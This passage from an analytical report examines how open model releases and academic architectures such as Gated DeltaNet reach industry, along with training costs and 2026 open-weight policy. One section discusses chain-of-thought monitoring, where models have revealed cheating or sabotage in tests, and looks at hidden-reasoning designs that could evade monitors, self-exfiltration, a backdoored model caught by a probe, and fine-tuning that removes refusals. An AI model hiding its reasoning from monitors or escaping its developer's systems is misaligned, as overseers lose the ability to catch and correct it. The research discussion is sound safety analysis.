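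The counts omit some use. The sparse model's figures cover only one of OpenAI's models, because the rest are on GitHub, and they exclude people who explore the models on Neuronpedia. In March the model had one derivative on Hugging Face. Both releases had fewer downloads at the later date. Interest may have faded after the announcement, but two counts are too few to establish a trend.

Downloads of the Deep Ignorance collection also show which parts people wanted. Two unfiltered models, the baseline and an earlier stage of it, accounted for 791 of the 2,598 model downloads. The unfiltered pretraining data was downloaded about 2,350 times, nearly as often as all the models combined. Some of these downloads may have been for studying filtering, which requires a baseline, but others may have come from people who wanted a well-documented ordinary transformer and its data and had no interest in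 the safety method.

A full count of follow-up papers would measure uptake better than downloads do, but nobody seems to have made one for these releases. OpenAI's sparse models have been public for only about a year and Steerling-8B for nine months, so more research may still follow, as it did with the mice.

### Is capability cost the main barrier?

Lower capability clearly matters to anyone who wants to build a useful model, but it is a less convincing explanation of why few academics study these designs. Researchers still use GPT-2 Small and Pythia, which are far weaker than current models. OpenAI has already paid to train its sparse models, and the one on Hugging Face has only 400 million parameters, so a student can run it on an ordinary computer. A student who wants to train a variation would have to pay for that training.

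Whether developers adopt a design also affects whether research on it seems worth doing. If they will never build weight-sparse models, a finding about one is useful mainly when it also holds for dense transformers. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that it might. Mostly the same tokens are easy or hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and the bridges between the two kinds of model transferred two edits successfully. A student choosing a project could reasonably want more evidence before spending a year on an unusual architecture.

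Deep Ignorance is a useful comparison because its filtering barely reduces the models' general ability. The models also load with the same standard software class as Pythia, while OpenAI's sparse model needs its own code. Yet the 18 models averaged 144 downloads each in the month to March, far fewer than the sparse model. So preserving general ability and working with standard software wasn't enough to attract many users. The models can't hold a conversation, and they are useful for studying a question about biological weapons that most language model researchers aren't asking.

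Model downloads may be a poor measure of how widely a training recipe has been adopted, however, because a developer can read about Deep Ignorance and filter its own data without downloading anything. Adopting Steerling-8B's concept layer is harder, because the developer must label the training data, add the layer and train the model to use it. EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with the nonprofit FAR.AI. Teaching other groups to train safer models could spread EleutherAI's methods further than the released models have.

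## Does what academics study reach frontier systems?

University research has changed the architecture of some very large models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra use designs that researchers first tested on models hundreds of times smaller in place of most attention layers. This is good evidence that academic work can affect what developers build. But it is a favourable case, because the researchers were offering lower computing costs, which companies already wanted.

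### A memory of fixed size

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the current query with the keys so far and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best:

*o*ₜ = Σ exp(*k*ᵢ · *q*ₜ) *v*ᵢ / Σ exp(*k*ᵢ · *q*ₜ)

The model therefore has to store the key and value of every earlier token in a KV cache. As the text gets longer, the cache grows and each new token takes more computation.

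Linear attention drops the exponential and usually the denominator as well. The sum can then be rearranged so that the keys and values combine into a single matrix *S*, which the model updates as it reads:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ,  *o*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

With keys and values of 128 numbers each, *S* contains 16,384 numbers however long the text is. An ordinary attention head of that size stores 256 numbers per token, or 256 million after a million tokens.

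But a matrix of this size can keep at most 128 key-value pairs fully separate, and beyond that they interfere with each other. Researchers have found better ways to manage the limited space. Mamba-2, a 2024 design by Tri Dao and Albert Gu, multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so everything in it fades at the same rate. DeltaNet looks up what the memory already holds for a key and replaces some or all of it with the new value. If a key currently retrieves 4 and the new value is 10, plain linear attention leaves 14. DeltaNet leaves 10 if it writes at full strength and 7 at half strength.

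Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two methods:

*S*ₜ = α*S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − β*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + β*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

Here α controls the fading and β the strength of the replacement, and the model sets both for each token. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could find a pass-key hidden in about 8,000 tokens. Mamba-2 succeeded 30.4% of the time and the new design, Gated DeltaNet, 91.8%. On a harder version that required finding a number, Gated DeltaNet succeeded only 29.6% of the time. Such weak recall is the main reason companies have kept some ordinary attention.

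### Why fast code mattered

The rule behind DeltaNet dates from 1960, and researchers first used it in a language model of this type in 2021. But Yang and colleagues write that DeltaNet "received limited attention due to computational inefficiency". Its original training algorithm processed tokens one after another, so it made poor use of graphics processors, which are fast because they multiply large matrices in parallel.

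Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found a way round this. They showed that DeltaNet's memory is equivalent to that of plain linear attention with each value replaced by a correction:

*S*ₜ = Σ *u*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ, where *u*ᵢ = β(*v*ᵢ − the value already stored for *k*ᵢ)

This let them split a text into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, and process each chunk with matrix multiplications, passing only *S* on to the next. With 64-token chunks, a passage of 8,192 tokens takes 128 consecutive steps instead of 8,192. The new algorithm let them train a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, and the model outperformed Mamba.

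The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay, which argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. DeltaNet was at this disadvantage for three years, until a better algorithm made it suit existing chips.

The researchers put their code in *Flash Linear Attention*, a free library that began in December 2023 and now covers nearly 40 designs. A user can swap one of them in for ordinary attention with a few lines of code. In one of the library's own tests, on 16,384-token texts, Gated DeltaNet took 1.0 milliseconds and a widely used fast version of ordinary attention took 5.0. In another, on 1,024-token texts, Gated DeltaNet took 0.63 milliseconds and ordinary attention took 0.16. Someone who tested only short texts would conclude that the new design was slower.

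A company also needs fast code for running the finished model. Many chatbot requests begin with the same long instructions, so serving software saves the computation for that shared opening and reuses it. With ordinary attention, the software can cut off the saved keys and values at almost any token. A fixed-size memory is usable only if the software saved it at exactly the right point, and saving it at every point would take too much space. vLLM (2026), which makes one of the main programs for serving models, redesigned part of the program's core with Moonshot to solve this problem for Kimi K3. Other models that mix ordinary attention layers with fixed-size memory layers can now use the same code.

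### From papers to large models

The Gated DeltaNet paper appeared in December 2024. Nine months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which uses the design in three of every four attention layers. NVIDIA's page for the model, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, lists the paper as a reference. When the vLLM team (2025) added support for Qwen3-Next, it thanked the Flash Linear Attention team for reviewing its code.

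Qwen3-Next, which has a hybrid architecture, was at first an alternative to Alibaba's standard models. Raschka notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) that Qwen3.5 brought this architecture into the main line, and Alibaba kept it through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

Moonshot developed the design further in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA lets each channel of the memory fade at its own rate. Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang, who had worked on DeltaNet, co-wrote the paper, so Moonshot had the original researchers' help as well as their code.

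| Model | Released | Parameters | Layers with a fixed-size memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | Lightning Attention, 7 in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet, 3 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | KDA, 3 in 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | Mamba-2, most |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | KDA, 3 in 4 |

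The developers mostly cite efficiency as their reason for choosing these architectures. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* says the new architecture is meant to make training and running models more efficient when texts are long and parameter counts are large. NVIDIA also chose its hybrid for speed, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports five times the output rate of other leading open models at similar accuracy, although those models differ from NVIDIA's in other ways too.

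Moonshot's comparison is better controlled, because it trained Kimi Linear and an ordinary-attention version with the same recipe. Kimi Linear needed up to 75% less KV cache, because three in four of its layers have none, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. It also scored higher on the tests. *Kimi Linear* also reports a smaller experiment that varied the ratio of KDA layers to ordinary ones and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5.77 with ordinary attention alone, 5.65 with three KDA layers to one ordinary layer, and 5.82 with fifteen to one. A company could therefore save money without losing quality, provided it kept some ordinary attention.

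### Would the savings have been enough?

MiniMax, NVIDIA and Alibaba chose three different fixed-memory designs, all to process long texts with less computation. This suggests that a fixed-memory design would have reached large models even if nobody had released the DeltaNet code. The release more likely affected which design companies chose and how soon. DeltaNet's better recall had been public since 2021 without attracting much interest, but Alibaba was using DeltaNet's successor within nine months of the successor's publication.

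The efficient algorithm and code seem to have mattered much more than any released weights. Alibaba and Moonshot trained their own models, so the academics' small checkpoints served at most as evidence that the design worked. A fairly small group of specialists developed the design, and companies adopted it before it became the default in research. Other researchers then ended up studying it simply because they had picked Qwen3.5. A safety-motivated group might therefore reach developers faster by releasing good training code than by trying to persuade the whole field.

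But the academics couldn't show that the design would work at full size. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (Li, 2026) describes how Zhong Yiran, who had studied linear attention since 2021, spent late 2023 looking for a company to test it with hundreds of billions of parameters. Zhong recalls being almost 99% sure it would work, but guesses that MiniMax's founder put the odds at about 50%. The project would take more than 80% of the company's research resources. MiniMax ran about 3,700 smaller training experiments before committing to it.

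Even then the result didn't last. A version with about 15 billion parameters and only linear attention had nearly matched a transformer, but larger versions had trouble finding details in long texts, so MiniMax put ordinary attention back in every eighth layer. At greater scale, this mixed design was weak at reasoning that links several facts. The team could fix this in small experiments, but its earlier benchmarks hadn't revealed the problem, and nobody knew what else they had missed. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in every layer for its M2 model.

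MiniMax dropped full attention again in M3, released in June 2026, this time for sparse attention, which keeps the earlier text but uses only selected parts of it. The company had started building agents that work through long histories of searches, code and error messages, and full attention required too much computation for these. According to MiniMax, M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token when the context is a million tokens long.

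Li also reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, from a rival Chinese company, uses Moonshot's KDA in 34 of its 45 layers and DeepSeek-style sparse attention in the other 11. Developers evidently borrow one another's published designs but drop them when their needs change.

### What closed developers use

None of these models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose closed models have generally been the most capable. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it beat the other models tested. Academic designs have therefore come close to the frontier, but outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models use them.

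Those developers don't publish their architectures, and their open releases may reveal little about them. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports a claim by the analyst Dylan Patel that OpenAI built GPT-OSS using only publicly known components, to release a useful model without revealing what it used in its best ones. A former Google DeepMind researcher told Goldman that Meta and Mistral had also kept proprietary information out of their open models. If Patel is right, academics who study GPT-OSS because OpenAI made it may learn less about OpenAI's leading models than they expect.

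There is some evidence about the general type of architecture that frontier systems use. In July 2025, a group that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote that the transformer underlies "nearly all frontier AI systems". Many hybrids would still fit that description, and the statement is more than a year old. Closed developers can also copy published ideas without saying so, so academics may have more influence than anyone can document.

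### Academics also follow companies

Academic research and company systems influence each other. *Complex KDA* (2026) studies Moonshot's attention design and acknowledges support from research institutions in Tübingen, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the European Commission, as well as computing time on publicly funded machines in four countries. Academics developed DeltaNet, a company extended it, and public money now pays for research on the company's version. The *Flash Linear Attention* library also began with academic designs, and has since added two attention methods from DeepSeek and a feature of GPT-OSS.

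Academics have good reason to think that understanding KDA will be useful, because Moonshot has tested it in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, far larger than any university could train. But when researchers start from companies' designs, a company with a popular model gains a great deal of influence over which questions they ask, whether or not it seeks that influence. Nobody seems to have measured how much architecture research starts this way.

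The success of linear attention is harder to attribute to universities because companies were involved well before Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet. Songlin Yang worked on the design as an MIT student during an internship at NVIDIA, with two NVIDIA researchers as co-authors.

### Releases that could make reasoning harder to read

Groups with other priorities can use releases in the same way, and some of the designs they promote may make models harder to oversee. Current reasoning models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives developers an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour. An automated monitor can read the chain of thought, and when models have cheated or carried out sabotage in tests, phrases such as "Let's hack" have often revealed it.

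Part of the argument is about architecture. Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A model with 60 layers therefore can't carry out hundreds of steps that each depend on the last in a single pass, and must write some intermediate results as text. Gated DeltaNet layers don't remove this limit, because each layer's memory feeds only that layer and those above it.

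Korbak and colleagues accept that the chain of thought may omit or misrepresent some of a model's reasoning. A model might write harmless-looking reasoning while doing the important part internally, and some dangerous acts need little reasoning. Training could also push the text away from readable English. Still, they expect the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems undetected, to need planning that shows up in the chain of thought.

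Models that reason in hidden states can take many more steps without writing any of them out. Coconut, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. Huginn, an open-weight model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, runs the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token.

These designs could carry more information from one reasoning step to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Much of a written chain of thought also only makes the sentences grammatical. Coconut's developers argue that a hidden state can keep several possible next steps open, whereas text would force the model to commit to one. If hidden reasoning turns out to be cheaper to run or more accurate, companies will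 have the same kind of reason to adopt it as they had for linear attention.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing body of work on hidden reasoning and cites at least four papers that followed Coconut and Huginn. These few papers don't prove that the releases caused the interest. Safety researchers have taken hidden reasoning seriously. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring to work. One is that a written chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, and the paper names hidden reasoning as the threat to this condition. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also lists hidden reasoning among mounting concerns.

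Open releases can also help with this problem. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites an experiment on a Coconut-style model with a deliberately implanted backdoor. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, detected the misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. Other researchers have tried translating hidden states into words. These methods may recover some of what readable text provides, but anyone can read text without first training a probe for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

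Diffusion language models are a less clear threat. Like Steerling-8B, the open-weight model LLaDA fills in hidden tokens over several passes, which lets it produce several tokens at once and use text on both sides of a gap. Only the partly completed text carries over from one pass to the next, so a monitor could read the drafts, although they might not follow the order of the reasoning. A diffusion model that carried over numbers instead of text would be closer to Coconut. But diffusion isn't inherently opaque, since Guide Labs chose it for a model meant to be readable.

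### What a readable design would need

The written chain of thought is probably the most readable feature that leading developers have all adopted. They adopted it because it makes models better at hard problems, and being able to monitor it was a by-product. Like linear attention, it offered companies something they already wanted, which a design whose only advantage is readability does not.

A readable design might still save developers money by making faults easier to find and fix, much as Alibaba has used sparse autoencoders to stop a model from switching languages. Those savings could outweigh a small loss of capability, which may be all that Steerling-8B's concept layer causes, but they probably wouldn't cover the extra computation that OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers need.

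Fast code might reduce the cost, and it is becoming easier to write. Kimi says that late in Kimi K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising code for graphics processors. A safety-motivated group with few engineers may soon be able to get a decent implementation of an unusual architecture. The architecture would still need testing at increasing sizes, because MiniMax's experience gives developers good reason to distrust results from small models.

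Companies adopted linear attention gradually, keeping some ordinary layers in case the new ones fell short. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers removes about three quarters of the KV cache, but making three quarters of a model readable might reveal very little if the important computation happens in the rest. A group promoting a partly readable design would have to show that important reasoning can't shift to the unreadable part.

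If a readable design remains more expensive, developers will need an outside reason to choose it, such as a customer or regulator that requires readability. Korbak and colleagues suggest milder pressure. They want developers to publish measurements of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, consider those measurements when deciding whether to train or deploy the model, and explain in its documentation any decision to use an architecture that can't be monitored. Employees of several leading developers co-wrote the paper, but they signed as individuals, and the recommendations don't bind their companies.

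## What do deliberate releases cost, and what could they make worse?

A safety-motivated group that releases a new design has to fund the design's early years, because other developers have little reason to fund it until it proves useful. Training one small model costs less than many people would expect, but maintaining a model family costs far more. A model good enough to compete with the best ones could also help people do harm.

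### What one model costs

A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a transformer is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' model with a layer of named concepts, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which gives

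6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations.

An H100 processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum, would need about 45,000 hours for this. That would cost $90,000 at $2 an hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, or $180,000 at $4 an hour.

The table applies the same method to Pythia. The Olmo 3 figures are the ones Ai2 reported.

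| Project | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 45,000 | $90,000 |
| Pythia, the 16 released models | 62,000 | $124,000 |
| Pythia, including an earlier set of all 16 | 124,000 | $247,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |

EleutherAI trained Pythia on older, slower A100 processors. Biderman and colleagues report that training one model of each size took 136,070 processor-hours, but the whole project took 544,280. The total was four times as large because they trained every size on two versions of the data, then retrained all the models to make the settings consistent. Half of the computing therefore went into models they replaced.

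The formula also underestimates the hours needed for single runs. It gives about 800,000 hours for Olmo 3 32B, which was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, but Ai2 used 1.7 times as many hours. It is therefore safer to treat $90,000 as a minimum.

It also leaves out several other costs, such as training the small models that Guide Labs used to learn how its design scales. Guide Labs also had to label its training text with concepts. A labelling model only has to read the text, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. If the labelling model were as large as Steerling-8B and read every token once, it would add a third to the computing cost.

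Staff cost much more than any of this. Five engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $1.25 million a year, 14 times the estimated price of the training run. Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in seed funding, about a hundred times that price, although it is also building a commercial product. Training a matched transformer for comparison would add little to the total at this size, so a group that can afford the engineers has no good financial reason to leave it out.

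### Ai2 in 2026

Researchers left Llama within a year of its peak, so a group that wants its model to stay in use has to pay for successors. Ai2's recent history suggests that this is hard even for a well-funded nonprofit. Much of the work that needs public data or checkpoints, including the tests of random rewards and the more realistic model organisms, now relies on Ai2's OLMo models.

In March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told the technology news site GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions was the best use of philanthropic money.

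Farhadi went to Microsoft, and others followed. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff on Microsoft's Superintelligence team, including the core of the group that built OLMo. Ai2 called this a small number of departures, and ten people are only about 5% of its roughly 200 staff, but a model family can depend on very few people.

Ai2's funding was changing too. Its main funder is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion fund created under instructions left by Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund is replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for particular proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy. All of Ai2's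 programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so any effect would mostly appear later.

Ai2 has other money for open models. In August 2025, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from NVIDIA for a project to build open models for science. Spread over five years, the $152 million comes to about $30 million a year. Each year's money would pay for 11 training runs the size of Olmo 3 32B if it all went on processor time, but it also has to cover other research and work at four universities. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the project's senior researchers, also helped lead OLMo and is among those who went to Microsoft, though she kept her university post. Noah Smith, who leads the project, has stayed at Ai2.

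In an interview Ai2 (2026) published in May, its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said "open models remain fundamental to what we do". He also listed scientific discovery, robotics and the environment among the institute's priorities.

Ai2 has since released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, and AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations, both in October 2026. Nine items it posted between August and November also cover satellite data, climate models and robot simulation, but none is a new general-purpose Olmo model. This fits the reported shift towards applied work. However, four months is a short time, and Ai2 would have little reason to build Olmo-core 3 if it meant to stop training large language models.

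A safety-motivated funder would face a worse version of the same problem. It would have to support several generations of a model to keep researchers using it, and as its team got better at training models, companies would be more likely to hire them away.

### What a developer can't undo

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have shut down its own service, but anyone with a copy could have kept using the models.

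In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), even strong supporters of open weights concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can publish a warning or a better model, but it can't fix the copies people already have.

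EleutherAI decided early on that these risks were worth taking. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, gave the reasons in a 2021 essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* OpenAI had already shown with GPT-3 that increasing a model's size made it much more capable, so Leahy expected other well-funded groups to build similar models whatever EleutherAI did. He argued that withholding one would mainly keep it from academics and independent researchers. He also argued that much safety research needs direct access to a large model, and that companies have an incentive to play down the faults in their own.

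The later history of Pythia supports the second argument, since researchers used it for work that no closed model allowed. The first depends on how far the release is behind what others already have. EleutherAI was following a company that had published its method a year earlier. A group that released the best model in the world couldn't say the same. (Leahy has since left EleutherAI and now campaigns for limits on how powerful AI systems may become.)

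In a reply to the open letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but doesn't accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main example is biology, where Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone create a threat quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of hearing about it, so evidence that openness helps in cybersecurity may not apply to biology.

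### Measuring the added risk

The relevant quantity for any particular release is its marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Put simply, it is

P(harm if the model is released) − P(harm if it is not).

A model that can provide dangerous information may still pose almost no marginal risk, because a search engine or an older model provides it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most hadn't compared models with such alternatives.

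Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both areas, and only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. The test was fairly demanding because it measured what the model could do after further training. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and capability tests can't show how many people would try to misuse a model or how many would succeed.

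The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described it as approaching the performance of the best American models. Releasing anything weaker than Kimi K3 now adds less risk than it would have a year earlier, but Kimi K3 itself is a much more serious case than GPT-OSS was.

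Judging each release only against the previous ones can hide a growing risk. If each of ten releases makes some kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, each increase looks small, but together they raise the chance of success by 63%. A developer may be right that its own release adds little risk because a slightly weaker model is already available, even if the whole series has made people less safe.

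### Research that speeds up AI

Releases can also speed up AI development even when nobody misuses them. For example, researchers can use open weights to make a model faster or better at handling long texts, and developers can then adopt those improvements without adopting any safety improvements.

Interpretability research has this effect too, as when an explanation of what transformers do well helped other researchers build a competitor to them. Anthropic studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, to understand transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tested state-space models, the group of designs that includes Mamba, on the same ability. Existing versions did poorly, so the researchers changed the design until it did well. Mamba's developers later used a similar test, and NVIDIA now uses Mamba layers in its Nemotron models.

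It is hard to say how much this matters, but one academic release probably speeds up progress only a little. Companies have large research teams of their own, and someone would probably have found the weakness in state-space models anyway. Even so, a group that counts every new paper on its model as a success should expect some of those papers to make AI more capable without making it easier to control.

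### Small models and competitive ones

Most of these worries are slight for a small research model. Steerling-8B did clearly worse than OLMo 2 7B on general tests, and people can already download much better models than either, so someone looking for help with an attack would have no reason to choose it. The same is true of Pythia and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. A small model trained on specialised data, such as data about viruses, would need a separate assessment, because general tests could miss an unusual ability.

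Researchers will use a weak model if it lets them do an experiment they can't do elsewhere, but companies and most other users want performance. A group that moved from research into that wider market would need a model close to the best open ones, which changes both the cost and the risk. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible assumption, the formula gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or $10.5 million for a single successful run. That is more than a hundred times the estimate for Steerling-8B.

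The group would also have to do a lot of capability research itself. Guide Labs lost performance through ordinary mistakes in its data and training schedule, and fixing such mistakes makes a model more capable whether or not anyone can interpret it. If a model built this way then matched the leading open models, the group would be releasing a model whose misuse it couldn't monitor. Readable concepts might help a responsible company control the model, but someone with the weights could use the same controls to strengthen behaviour the developer had tried to suppress.

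A group could reduce the danger by keeping the weights of its largest model private and publishing smaller models, the training code and the results of matched comparisons. Outsiders would then have to trust the group's account of the largest model. This might be an acceptable drawback, since Alibaba and Moonshot adopted linear attention from papers and code and trained their own models.

### The politics of open weights in 2026

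Until the summer of 2026, a group planning a release mostly didn't need to plan around US policy. Then Kimi K3 appeared, and officials again discussed limiting the use of Chinese models. They considered restrictions on government purchasing, security warnings and other regulatory pressure, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have denied Americans access to the laboratories' technology without a licence. In June, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the administration had held back from listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing, even though a panel of officials had approved the move.

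On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published the open letter supporting open weights. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta were among them, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI but not Anthropic or Ai2. Ai2's absence may mean little, because an organisation can support open models without signing every letter about them.

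The signatories asked the government to avoid early restrictions, give researchers and start-ups more access to computing, and invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also argued that openness may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe, because outsiders can find faults that a closed developer misses.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, Axios reported. Amodei denied ever having wanted a ban and argued that it would do little about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to carry out attacks. Anthropic instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against companies that copy its models' abilities on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have money at stake, since a ban would protect Anthropic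 from cheaper competitors and NVIDIA sells the processors people use to run open models.

A day after Amodei's reply, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter about the speed of development itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei signed this one. A safety-motivated group that shares the employees' concern has more reason to worry about the research its release might speed up.

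The US government has so far largely left open weights alone. In August, three people familiar with the White House's plan for vetting advanced models said it would exempt open-weight ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). By mid-October, the government still hadn't put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November, it introduced rules on remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Those rules may affect who can train the next models, but they don't stop anyone from downloading existing ones.

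Congress has put more emphasis on offering an alternative. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They compared Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and then took years to remove. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models, and advised American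 companies against using them. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Researchers' most immediate issue is their reliance on Qwen. New restrictions could make it awkward for an American university to use the next version, though they couldn't erase the copies researchers already have. Some researchers might then look for another default, which could benefit a safety-motivated group with a good small model.

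Public money may also be available for American open models, but Congress wants something cheap and capable enough to compete with Qwen and Kimi, so a readable model would have to meet those aims too. New rules seem fairly unlikely to affect small research models. The reported White House plan exempts all open-weight models, and Amodei welcomed industry proposals for testing that would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

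### What else the money could buy

The processor time for Steerling-8B cost an estimated $90,000, and the first Gemma Scope would have cost almost exactly the same at that rate. For that amount, a group that also had the storage and engineers could produce either one new model or several hundred autoencoders for a model researchers already use. The funding request that helped start the rewrite of TransformerLens was for only $13,000.

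More versions of Pythia are another possibility, since only its smallest sizes have ten runs each. Nine extra runs at both 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters would take

9 × 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.2 × 10²² operations,

which comes to about $86,000. The larger size is the one at which Pythia began to add common numbers more accurately than rare ones, so researchers could check whether that happens at the same point in every run.

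Publishing checkpoints could cost even less. At two bytes per parameter, 154 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 2.5 terabytes. Developers normally save some during training in case a run crashes, so the main obstacle to publishing them is permission. A funder can't buy permission from a company that wants to keep its methods private, but it could offer to store and document the files for a company willing to release them.

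These purchases would help researchers sooner than an unfamiliar model would, because they are for models people already use. They are probably better value for a group that mainly wants to understand current AI, but they do much less for a group that wants developers to build something different. Good tools for ordinary transformers may even make that default harder to displace. Google and Alibaba also pay for autoencoders for their own models, so a donor might only replace money that a company would have spent. Few companies have a similar reason to pay for readable designs.

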